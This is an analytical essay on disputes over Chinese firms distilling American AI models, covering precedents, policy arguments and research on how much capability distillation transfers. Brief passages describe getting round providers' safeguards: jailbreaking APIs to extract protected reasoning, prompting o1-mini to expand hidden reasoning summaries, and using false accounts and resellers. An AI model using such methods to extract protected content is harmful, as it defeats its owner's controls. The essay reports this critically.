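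Later that year Hugging Face, a New York company with French founders, released Zephyr. Hugging Face made it by training a model from the French developer Mistral on two datasets that researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing had created with OpenAI's models. One held conversations written by GPT-3.5, and the other held GPT-4's scores for various models' answers. The researchers and Hugging Face both worked in public. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford trained a model called s1 on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Google had not yet hidden those traces.

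Since then, many makers of open datasets have switched to Chinese models as teachers. OpenThoughts, a project run largely by American academics, collected 1.2 million reasoning examples from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. NVIDIA trained its Llama-Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The Commerce Ministry is therefore right that American companies' research reports disclose distillation from Chinese models. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows this, so NVIDIA had permission, which OpenAI had not given DeepSeek. The ministry's better point is that Chinese developers give away models that anyone may distil, while the leading American labs mostly don't.

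Nathan Lambert, whose institute builds the open Olmo models, considers synthetic data perhaps the most useful tool AI researchers have for improving models day to day. He writes in Interconnects that any such data from a model you don't own is "arguably distillation". By that standard, his own institute distils on a large scale. To produce synthetic data for Olmo 3, it used millions of hours of processor time on Frontier, an American government supercomputer, and cloud credits from a federal research programme.

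xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the most awkward example for the accusers. When Musk sued OpenAI, its lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own. Musk answered that AI companies generally do this. When the lawyer asked whether that meant yes, he said "Partly", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models*. His answer doesn't establish which models xAI used, how much it took or how much it gained. But he was testifying against his own company's interest, and the American agencies count xAI's Grok among the models that Chinese firms have distilled.

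In China the practice is at least as open. In November 2026 Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Besides the Shanghai project that trained Qwen on o1's answers, Reuters found an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, reported using GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, and training a smaller model to organise such teams.

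Reuters concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. Chinese companies now write software to collect models' answers automatically and employ specialists to prepare those answers for training. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a team pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question, keeps it if it is useful, and can train on it repeatedly. In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies published a policy package for AI in manufacturing that includes support for distillation. Reuters found no document with instructions for companies to distil American models in particular.

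| Student | Teacher | What the teacher's owner allowed | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, 2023 | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | No competing models | Stanford's researchers published it |
| Zephyr, 2023 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | No competing models | Hugging Face published it |
| s1, 2025 | Gemini | No competing models | The researchers published it |
| Llama-Nemotron, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1, among others | Distillation | NVIDIA published it |
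| Small Qwen models, 2025 | GPT-4 and GPT-4o | No competing models | Alibaba's researchers published it |
| xAI's models | OpenAI's models | No competing models | Musk testified |
| Chinese firms' models, 2026 | Claude | No competing models, and no sales to Chinese companies | Anthropic accused them |

These examples show that distillation is not suspect in itself. They also show that developers in several countries have trained on outputs whose owners restricted that use, although it is debatable whether a research model like Alpaca or s1 "competes" with anything.

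These precedents do less to defend the firms that Anthropic accused. Academics who name their teacher model in a paper give its owner a chance to object, which a company working through thousands of false accounts is trying to prevent. The scale also differs, since the Shanghai project used thousands of examples, whereas Anthropic counted tens of millions of exchanges a month by Alibaba. Training on another model's outputs is widespread, but there is no comparable public record of American or European developers collecting those outputs in the way Anthropic describes.

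### The leading labs took other people's work first

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google trained their models on enormous amounts of text by people who had not agreed to it. Many writers and programmers find it hard to sympathise when these companies complain that someone has trained on their outputs without permission. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

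Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has based a proposal on the charge of hypocrisy, and Willison (2026) quotes the proposal with interest in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* Thompson wants Congress to declare that collecting data to train models is fair use, which would protect the labs from copyright suits. In return, the same law would stop the labs from forbidding distillation in their terms of service, "for U.S. companies at a minimum".

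This bargain is fairer than the present arrangement, in which the labs claim a freedom that they deny to their own customers. But it wouldn't necessarily help Moonshot or Alibaba, because Congress could limit the right to American companies. Authors would also lose their claims against the labs and get nothing from the right to distil.

The charge that OpenAI is hypocritical is a weak defence of the accused firms. DeepSeek says that it pretrained V3 on web pages and e-books, so it too used people's work without asking. If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek then took from OpenAI as well. Anyone who thinks that training on other people's work without permission is wrong should object to what both companies did.

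The lawsuit over pirated books also suggests a better test than "they did it too", which is to judge how a company obtained material separately from how it used it. Before the settlement, the judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic now makes a similar distinction when it accepts distillation as a method but objects to distillers' use of false accounts. To be consistent, it must also accept that it was wrong to download the pirated books.

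### Whom the ban protects

The leading labs sell a general-purpose tool but forbid customers to use it to build a competing one. China's Commerce Ministry regards this as an abuse of market power. It complained, in Global Times' translation, of "overly broad geographic restrictions and other unfair terms" in American companies' user agreements, and suggested that the distillation allegations were meant to justify those terms.

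The complaint about geography is less persuasive from the Chinese government, whose censors have long blocked ChatGPT, but the point about competition doesn't depend on who makes it. A restriction on learning from the best available models does the most harm to developers who can't afford to build such models. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, because a laboratory can buy answers as it needs them instead of spending a large sum on its own cluster. In a later post for Interconnects, he calls "distillation attacks" a "horrible term" because he fears it will permanently associate the whole technique, which universities and ordinary businesses depend on, with the conduct of a few firms.

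The damage to research so far looks small. According to Lambert, American academics and builders of open models worried a great deal about the labs' terms in 2022 and 2023. The worry faded later in 2024, and no lab has taken action against a smaller developer. But a graduate student who trains on GPT's answers still depends on OpenAI continuing not to act.

A greater danger for these developers is that the government will act against open models themselves. In July 2026, after reports that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models, nearly 200 American startups and other companies, including Y Combinator and Proton, wrote to President Trump to oppose one. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI infrastructure company Particle, said a ban would make hundreds of companies collapse at once and would benefit Anthropic because startups would have to pay it more, according to The Standard's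 *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-source*. Lambert (2026) warned in *6 months to live for open models* that policy could make open models "a permanent second class citizen".

In a statement in late July, soon after the startups' letter, the Commerce Ministry presented it as a defence of distillation, according to Curierul Național's *China respinge posibilele sancțiuni americane împotriva companiilor de IA*, a Romanian report. According to The Standard, however, the startups were asking for continued access to Chinese open-weight models. A company can want to run Kimi K3 without thinking that Moonshot was entitled to train it on Claude. But Washington might use the distillation as a reason to block access to the models, which would hurt American customers who had distilled nothing.

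The labs have a reasonable answer to the complaint that their terms restrict competition. If any rival could freely train on their models' answers, the labs would have less reason to spend billions on a new model and more reason to stop selling API access and offer only finished products. Lambert mentions that possibility, although he doubts that any leading lab will give up its API soon. If the labs did close their APIs, academics would lose far more than they lose under the present terms. The complaint is strong enough to justify an exemption for researchers and small developers, which the labs already grant in practice, but it is much less helpful to Alibaba, one of the largest technology companies in the world.

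### What the accusers stand to gain

Anthropic wants tighter controls on the export of advanced chips to China. Rapid progress by Chinese developers seems to weaken the case for these controls, because it suggests that they don't work. In its February 2026 post, Anthropic argued that the progress depended in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models, and that extraction on this scale itself required advanced chips. Critics understandably find this argument convenient for Anthropic, because it would turn apparent evidence against export controls into an argument for them.

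OpenAI and Anthropic may also have asked the American government to restrict open releases associated with unauthorised distillation, according to reports mentioned in IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026). Such a restriction would remove some of their cheapest competitors. OpenAI's position is unclear, because it later signed a letter supporting open-weight models, which Microsoft organised and 235 companies signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). The two positions are consistent if OpenAI objects only to open models built by unauthorised distillation, but the restriction's effect would then depend heavily on who decides which models those are.

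Critics also point to the timing of the accusations. OpenAI first accused DeepSeek in the same week that R1 alarmed investors. On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable. The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026) noted that the American agencies published their advisory in September, weeks before Xi Jinping was due in Washington. China's Commerce Ministry objected in particular to the use of security agencies, which it said tied the interests of individual companies to national security.

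Moonshot's staff answered Kratsios with a joke. They wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so they must have trained a frontier model in 15 days and deserved a Guinness record. The exchange is reported in *美國近200家初創企業聯名上書特朗普* (2026), published by 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site that does not guarantee the accuracy of its reports. The joke is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot made K3 entirely out of Fable. It doesn't rebut the narrower charge that Moonshot used Fable late in K3's development, and it omits the days in June when Fable was first on sale.

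The timing of the accusations is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. A rival's impressive new model gives a lab good reason to search its records for signs of copying, so accusations would cluster around releases even if the accusers were sincere. Almost any date in 2026 also fell within a few weeks of a summit, a hearing or a new chip rule. Publishing also had a downside for Anthropic, which had to admit that companies it had banned had used its models for months.

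Lambert's view is useful here because he agrees with the critics on some points and with Anthropic on others. He thinks Anthropic put DeepSeek first in its February post because Americans know the name, even though DeepSeek's use of Claude was tiny. He also thinks Anthropic's concern is fair, and that restricting chip sales would have far more effect than trying to stop distillation. So someone with no competitor to hold back can still favour export controls. The accusers' interests are a good reason to discount their policy advice, but not much help in deciding whether the accounts existed.

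### Open use and false accounts

The accusers object to how the Chinese firms obtained the outputs, not to distillation itself. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the companies sent requests "through multiple pathways to gain unauthorized access". On this view, Alpaca and the Claude campaigns share little beyond a training method.

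The distinction is sound, but the accusers apply it to conduct that varies widely in seriousness. The agencies complain, for example, that Chinese firms saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers. This breaks the rules, but the practice is familiar to many office workers. Buying access through a reseller because the provider won't sell to your country is more serious, since someone must conceal the customer's identity. Manipulating a model into outputting protected reasoning circumvents a safeguard that its owner built to prevent this. Lambert dislikes the accusers' vocabulary but agrees that some Chinese labs have been hacking or jailbreaking APIs and that stopping them is important.

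Defenders of the Chinese firms can reply that the false accounts exist only because Anthropic won't sell to Chinese companies. That explains the concealment, and someone who thinks the regional ban is unjust may even excuse it, but it wouldn't make the practice ordinary. None of the four arguments addresses the accusation that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude, which, if true, wronged those customers as well as Anthropic.

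Elon Musk has said that xAI, an American company, trained "partly" on OpenAI's outputs. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs for competing models, wherever the customer is. If American agencies object to breaking such terms, xAI may have done the same thing as Alibaba. If they object to deception, they should say so instead of talking generally about extracting capabilities.

### The talks in Chengdu

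Chinese officials have been more flexible in private than in the Commerce Ministry's statement. In July 2026, officials from the American Commerce Department met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that collecting outputs from leading American models could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property, according to three people who described the talks to Reuters. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique but said it was open to acting in cases of such theft. An American official said it made no concrete commitments.

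The offer meant little as it stood, because it depended on what counts as theft of intellectual property. Two months later the Commerce Ministry said that the American accusations had no basis in law, though it conceded that some ways of collecting a model's outputs might be unacceptable.

In the months before Reuters published its review, Chinese developers asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their outputs for training begins, according to one unnamed person cited by Reuters. The ministry didn't comment. If this account is true, the firms seem to privately recognise a boundary that Chinese officials don't mention in public. They may also just want to know what Beijing will defend, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions in July over distillation that amounted to theft.

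### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that distillation as such is legitimate. Anthropic has said so in nearly the same terms as the Chinese government. Their disagreement about the facts comes down to four questions:

1. Did the named firms collect outputs through false accounts and extract protected reasoning? Anthropic says that it traced the accounts. The Commerce Ministry says the accusations are groundless, without offering another explanation for the traffic.
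2. How much of the Chinese models' ability came from this? An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people who know Chinese developers' operations said that it was only one factor among several.
3. Does a student model inherit the teacher's safeguards? Anthropic warns that copied models may lack them. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, argues that open models can be safer because outsiders can inspect them and find their flaws, according to Huanqiu's *致信总统表达立场，坚持要用中国模型，美初创企业反对搞涉中国AI禁令* (2026), which is a different claim and could be true even if Anthropic is right.
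4. Can anyone stop unauthorised distillation while still selling access to a model? The leading labs are spending money on the assumption that they can at least make it harder. Thompson considers it nearly impossible, because a distiller is only sending questions to an API, and Lambert has much the same view of attempts to stop it completely.

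## How much capability distillation transfers

Training on a teacher model's answers can greatly improve a student model at tasks like those the answers cover, but it usually does much less for other tasks. The effect varies widely. In published experiments, training on a stronger model's outputs did almost nothing for broad ability in 2023, nearly tripled a mathematics score in 2025, and made a programming model slightly worse in 2026. None of these experiments used an accused company's flagship model, so they indicate only what those companies could have gained.

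### The imitators of 2023

Soon after Alpaca, several teams reported that small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. Vicuna's developers claimed that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such claims by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. In blind comparisons on 255 new prompts, about 70 crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

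The imitators did much worse on tests with right and wrong answers. They scored no better than their base models, and sometimes worse, on general knowledge, factual questions and programming. Adding more ChatGPT data didn't help. When the researchers asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, their best imitator wrote an overview, a neat list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did. But the content was wrong, and a crowd worker without expertise could easily miss that.

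A narrower experiment went far better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. A model trained on those came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on the test. So even in 2023, a developer could copy a particular skill if it collected examples of it.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" (Gudibande et al., 2023) used roughly a thousandth as much data as pretraining requires, and suggested that imitators might close the gap with a vastly larger dataset or a better base model. The large Chinese developers now have both. DeepSeek's V3 has about 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the 2023 study. If the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba averaged 3,000 tokens each, they would total 453 billion tokens, about 3,000 times the study's largest dataset. The 2023 result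 is therefore a poor guide to what Alibaba can do, although the warning that style fools human judges still applies.

### What reasoning traces changed

Developers who imitated frontier models in 2023 trained their own on ordinary chat answers. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, offered something better to copy because it worked through problems at length before answering. Ten weeks later, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) reported in *O1 Replication Journey* that they had distilled it. The same Shanghai Jiao Tong University team also made the bilingual dataset of 10,750 examples. OpenAI hid the reasoning traces, so the team prompted o1-mini, a smaller version of the model, to expand its summaries into full reasoning. They then fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on tens of thousands of the results.

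The student solved 13 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 12 for o1-preview, an early version of o1. The paper's subtitle therefore says that the student surpassed o1-preview, but a lead of one problem in 30 means very little. The student's teacher, o1-mini, solved 21 problems, so it also beat o1-preview, as *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) points out.

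After Huang and colleagues trained a general Qwen model on the bilingual dataset, automatic graders rated its everyday answers much higher, with scores rising from 81.6 to 88.0 on one test and from 77.2 to 87.2 on another. Its factual accuracy fell slightly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 10.6% to 10.4%, and fell further on a Chinese test, from 69.1% to 62.7%. Training on reasoning traces had made the student's answers fuller and more careful without giving it more facts, much as training on ChatGPT's conversations had in 2023.

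DeepSeek's experiment is the most useful because it compared distillation with the main alternative, reinforcement learning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used R1 to generate about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned several smaller open models on them, with no reinforcement learning. It also trained one of the same base models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher. The table also includes scores for Alibaba's own chat version of that model, taken from the s1 project described below.

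| Test | Alibaba's chat version | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself | Share of the gap to R1 closed by distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 | 86% |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.0 | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 | 58% |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, and by 25 points on AIME. The last column also suggests that careful working transfers better than knowledge. The student closed much less of the gap on GPQA Diamond than on the two mathematics tests. The mathematics tests depend mostly on careful working, whereas GPQA Diamond's doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics also require a lot of knowledge.

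But the result depends heavily on the size of the student. DeepSeek's full-size base model, with 671 billion parameters, reached 77.9 on AIME by reinforcement learning alone. The finished R1, which also learned from worked examples, scored 79.8, less than two points more. The large model needed a teacher much less than the 32-billion-parameter model did. By DeepSeek's account, the worked examples didn't come from a stronger model's reasoning, so a better teacher might have added more. Still, the companies that Anthropic accuses build very large models of their own, so it would be a mistake to expect the 25-point gain from a 32-billion-parameter student to carry over to them.

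DeepSeek also tested reinforcement learning on a small Qwen mathematics model that could not have seen o1's reasoning, because Alibaba released it in August 2024, the month before o1 came out. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So a developer can produce long reasoning without copying it from OpenAI, though the result is much weaker with a small model.

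### A thousand examples

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, showed that a capable student model can improve with as few as 1,000 reasoning traces. They collected 59,000 questions with traces from Google's Gemini and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and cleanly formatted. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The model had solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems before fine-tuning and solved 15 afterward. It solved 17 when the researchers kept it from finishing too early by adding "Wait" to its reasoning, which often made it check its work. The Gemini model that produced the traces solved 18.

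A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, and only 53.6% of those in the dataset had correct answers. Most likely, Qwen had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and training on the traces led it to apply that knowledge by working at length, checking and starting again. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain. Picking 1,000 at random, or taking the longest 1,000, gave results around 30% worse on AIME than the researchers' careful selection.

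The s1 paper also lists results for other 32-billion-parameter models that learned from reasoning traces:

| Student | Teacher | Training examples | Student's AIME 2024 score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 17,000 | 43.3 | 50.0 |
| s1, without the added "Wait" | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,000 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| Bespoke-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 17,000 | 63.3 | 79.8 |
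| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | DeepSeek-R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 79.8 |

Every student scored between 79% and 91% of its teacher's score. A better teacher mattered more than more examples. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B were trained on the same number of examples, but Bespoke-32B, whose teacher was R1, scored 20 points higher. Increasing the number of R1 examples from 17,000 to 800,000 added only nine points.

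Exchange counts are therefore a poor measure of what a company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's first report were far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million, but 150 times as many as s1 used. If DeepSeek chose them well, they could have improved its model at a particular skill. After the first few million, the rest of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges could have added little.

### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

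A follower might reasonably assume that it should copy the best model available. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found that this is not always so. The team, mostly at Apple, trained students and teachers of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, using up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts how well a student will do. In simplified form it is

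L_S = L_T + g(L_T) · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and teacher's losses in predicting ordinary text, where lower is better. The student has N parameters and learns from D tokens. The researchers estimated the constants A, B, α, β and γ from their experiments. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more text. g stands for a longer expression that grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to mimic.

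Improving the teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. In an invented example, a teacher with a loss of 2.4 might have a student that trails it by 0.20, at 2.60. Improving the teacher to 2.2 might widen the gap to 0.25 but still lower the student's loss to 2.45. Improving it again to 2.0 might widen the gap to 0.55, which would raise the student's loss to 2.55. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. It depends on how well the student can learn compared with the teacher, and size is only part of that. The effect may partly explain Lambert's observation that the best teacher is often an unexpected, smaller model.

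Busbridge and colleagues also found that a student trained on ordinary text eventually matches or beats a distilled one, if its developer has enough data and computing power. Below that point distillation is more efficient, but only if the teacher already exists or has other uses. A developer that must pay to train a teacher for a single student would do better to train the student directly. Smaller developers that distil from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models avoid this expense because those companies have already paid for the teacher. The advantage is greatest when computing power is scarce, so distillation is worth more to a Chinese developer short of chips than to an American one with plenty.

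The formula doesn't apply directly to distilling Claude or GPT. Its students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for every token, which an API doesn't provide, and they learned during pretraining, whereas developers who distill through an API mostly do so in post-training. The largest model in the study is also tiny by current standards. The general lesson, that a student must already be fairly good to benefit much from an excellent teacher, is probably sound, because the 2023 imitators and DeepSeek's smaller students also improved with the size of the base model.

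### Copying agents

By 2026, the accused companies were mostly trying to copy agentic skills, the ability to carry out long tasks with software tools, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. These skills are harder to copy than a solution to a mathematics problem, because every action changes the situation and the student model soon reaches situations that the teacher model's records don't cover.

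In an experiment in *SWE-OPD* (2026), a paper on training programming agents, researchers fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model working on 5,000 programming tasks. The smaller model's scores on three programming tests fell by 3.1%, 1.4% and 2.5%. The records included the larger model's failed and unfinished attempts, most of which a real distiller would discard. The researchers kept them to compare training methods on equal terms.

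Selecting the records carefully seems to make a large difference. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained on small sets of chosen agent runs improved their scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, by up to 63%. This is a relative gain, so going from 10% to 16% of the bugs would count as 60%. The paper adds that the base model must already understand code and know how to use tools, which is the condition s1 suggested for mathematics. MiniMax's M2.5, which meets that condition, gained 16.67% on a set of Java problems and reached 43.75%, which the paper reports as the best result for an open model.

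Besides access to an excellent agent, a distiller needs a good base model, tests that separate successful runs from failures, and the judgment to tell which successes are worth learning from. Chinese developers have all three. The more of this work a company does itself, the less sense it makes to describe the result as Claude's ability copied into another model.

### Can the student pass the teacher?

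Huang and colleagues warned that a distilled model cannot exceed its teacher's capabilities, and that researchers who rely on distillation will always have to wait for others to make breakthroughs. If they are right, distillation could help other developers approach the leading labs but not overtake them.

In several 2026 experiments, however, students outscored their teachers after on-policy distillation, in which the teacher grades the student's own answers. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter student averaged 76.1% on six tests, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8%. The size difference is a little misleading, because the teacher uses only about 3 billion of its parameters on any one token. The same student scored below its teacher when trained with the ordinary form of on-policy distillation.

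*Dr. OPD* (2026) shows that a student can exceed the ceiling on pure imitation if it also learns from its own successes and failures. The method checks whether the student's final answer is right and uses the result to decide which parts of the teacher's guidance the student should follow more closely. A 1.7-billion-parameter student trained this way beat its 4-billion-parameter teacher on average in mathematics, while a student that only imitated the teacher remained well behind.

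Lambert, in Interconnects, recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of that lead to good internal distillation from Opus. He thinks a Chinese model is unlikely to pass the American frontier in the same way, but he rejects the claim that it never could.

This is harder to do with a competitor's model if its API doesn't grade each token. A follower could fine-tune its own largest model on Claude's text and then use that model to teach smaller ones, but the first step would lose some of Claude's ability. The 2026 experiments also used mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. There is less reason to expect a student to overtake its teacher at legal advice, where its good answers are hard to recognise.

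These experiments also help to separate the teacher's contribution from the student's own practice. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), the best method, which builds the teacher's preferences into reinforcement learning, raised one student's mathematics score from 44.45 to 56.02, compared with 52.80 for reinforcement learning without a teacher. By those figures, the teacher accounted for 3.2 of the 11.6 points gained, or a little over a quarter. The proportion would be different for another student, teacher or skill. Nobody outside the companies that develop Kimi K3 and Qwen knows what it is for those models.

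### What the answers cost

The American accusers emphasise how cheap distillation is. A rough calculation supports them, but the result is sensitive to how long the answers are. Suppose that each exchange produces 3,000 tokens of output, and that the distiller pays $25 per million. The 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report would then cost

16,000,000 × 3,000 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $1.2 million.

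Lambert assumes much longer answers, of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which is reasonable if most of them contain extensive reasoning.

| Exchanges | 3,000 tokens each | 10,000 tokens each | 25,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million (three companies, February report) | $1.2 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| 151 million (Alibaba, September report) | $11.3 million | $37.8 million | $94.4 million |

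Providers also charge for input, which can make up most of the bill when an agent rereads a long program at every step. But the accused companies allegedly shared subscriptions and used resellers, so they may have paid far less than full price.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and the leading labs' training runs have grown a great deal since. At 3,000 tokens an exchange, Alibaba's bill would be around a tenth of GPT-4's cost or less, but with the longest answers it would approach the full cost. The bill is more significant relative to a follower's own spending. DeepSeek's technical report put the final training run of V3 at about $5.6 million in rented chip time, excluding earlier research, and the lowest estimate for Alibaba is twice that.

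A distiller that buys a model's answers still needs a pretrained model, so the answers are not a substitute for a training run. The distiller saves the cost of producing the same data another way, for instance by paying programmers and mathematicians to write solutions or by running its own experiments until something works. Lambert adds that some companies have more money than they can spend on chips, so buying answers may be worthwhile for them even at a high price.

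### How much of the Chinese progress is distillation?

In April 2026 the White House science office wrote in a memo, quoted by Defense One (2026), that models from unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In September US security agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two statements are compatible, since a company can rely on distillation and still produce models inferior to the originals. But experiments support the White House's claim much better, because student models that only imitate generally fall short of their teachers. The agencies have published nothing that shows how much worse Qwen or Kimi would be without the outputs of American models.

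The American official who told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for the narrowing gap gave no breakdown either. According to The Straits Times, the two people familiar with Chinese developers who disagreed with the official named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Moonshot has told Chinese media that K3's improvements came from architectural changes, not distillation, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. All of these people have an interest in the answer, since American officials want support for tougher measures and Chinese developers want credit for their work.

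Lambert's estimate is more useful because he shows his reasoning. He calculates that the Moonshot and MiniMax exchanges in Anthropic's February report totaled between 150 and 400 billion tokens. His institute's fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and he thinks one ten times as large would be reasonable. He therefore accepts that the two companies could have improved their post-training meaningfully, but he doesn't consider distillation "a crucial factor" in what Chinese labs can do in post-training. Turning Claude's outputs into a better model is difficult research, and reinforcement learning at scale requires a company to generate most of the text with its own model. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model.

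Lambert wrote that in February 2026, and Anthropic's later figures weaken his argument about volume, though not his point about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's count of exchanges for two weeks of July was 80 times the number he dismissed. At his estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would amount to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, or 10% to 26% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The true figure is probably well below that, because Alibaba also used Claude for other work and many of an agent's answers are short commands, but it is still too much data to dismiss as a small team's experiment.

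The history of the gap between US and Chinese models doesn't show how much distillation helped to narrow it. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published by SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger defences against distillation, nonetheless warns that convergence "does not establish causation", because test scores can't separate a company's own progress from what it copied. On SCSP's approximate figures, the Chinese models did most of their catching up before February 2025, over a year before the largest campaigns that Anthropic has counted. That timing fits badly with the idea that the volume of copying drives Chinese progress. But a small amount of copying can have a large effect when a skill is new, as s1 showed, and nobody has published counts for late 2024, when OpenAI believes DeepSeek was taking data from its API.

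Benchmark scores may also exaggerate what Chinese developers have achieved, whether or not they used distillation. Lambert says they approach benchmarks differently from American labs, which makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Distillation could add to this effect if a company collects answers to the kinds of problems that appear in well-known tests. The student model would then be strong on those tests but ordinary on other tasks, like the 2023 model that learned Natural Questions.

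If "core" means that most of what Qwen or Kimi can do came from Claude, the agencies are almost certainly wrong, given how much comes from pretraining. They might be right in a more limited sense. Lambert says that copying a leading model can produce "massive performance boosts" where a company lacks its own training process for a skill, and he considers Claude's agentic behaviour especially worth copying. Without American outputs, the Chinese companies might have developed good programming agents, which are among the products customers pay most for, noticeably later. The experiments make this plausible, but they don't show whether the delay would have been weeks or a year.

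### The late arrival of GLM-5.5

The best way to find out how much capability distillation transfers would be to stop smaller developers from distilling frontier models and see what happens. Something like this may have begun in autumn 2026. On 26 November, Reuters reported that Z.AI (which Anthropic calls Zhipu) had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. In The Business Times' version of the story, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), two people familiar with the matter described the delay, and one of them attributed it partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

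If this is right, it is the first public sign that losing access to the outputs of American models delays a Chinese developer. It would also mean that Z.AI had relied on those outputs enough to plan its schedule around them.

But the claim that safeguards caused the delay comes from one anonymous person, who said they were "partly" the cause. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters. GLM-5.5 has around 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind the company's other recent work. AI companies often miss release dates, and such an increase in size would be enough to explain a delay of a few weeks.

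The American government also tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres on 19 November. According to Reuters' source, Z.AI had still hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into 2027. The rule took effect only 11 days before the end of November, so it probably didn't cause much of the original delay. Any further delay will be almost impossible to attribute to one restriction or the other, because both now apply.

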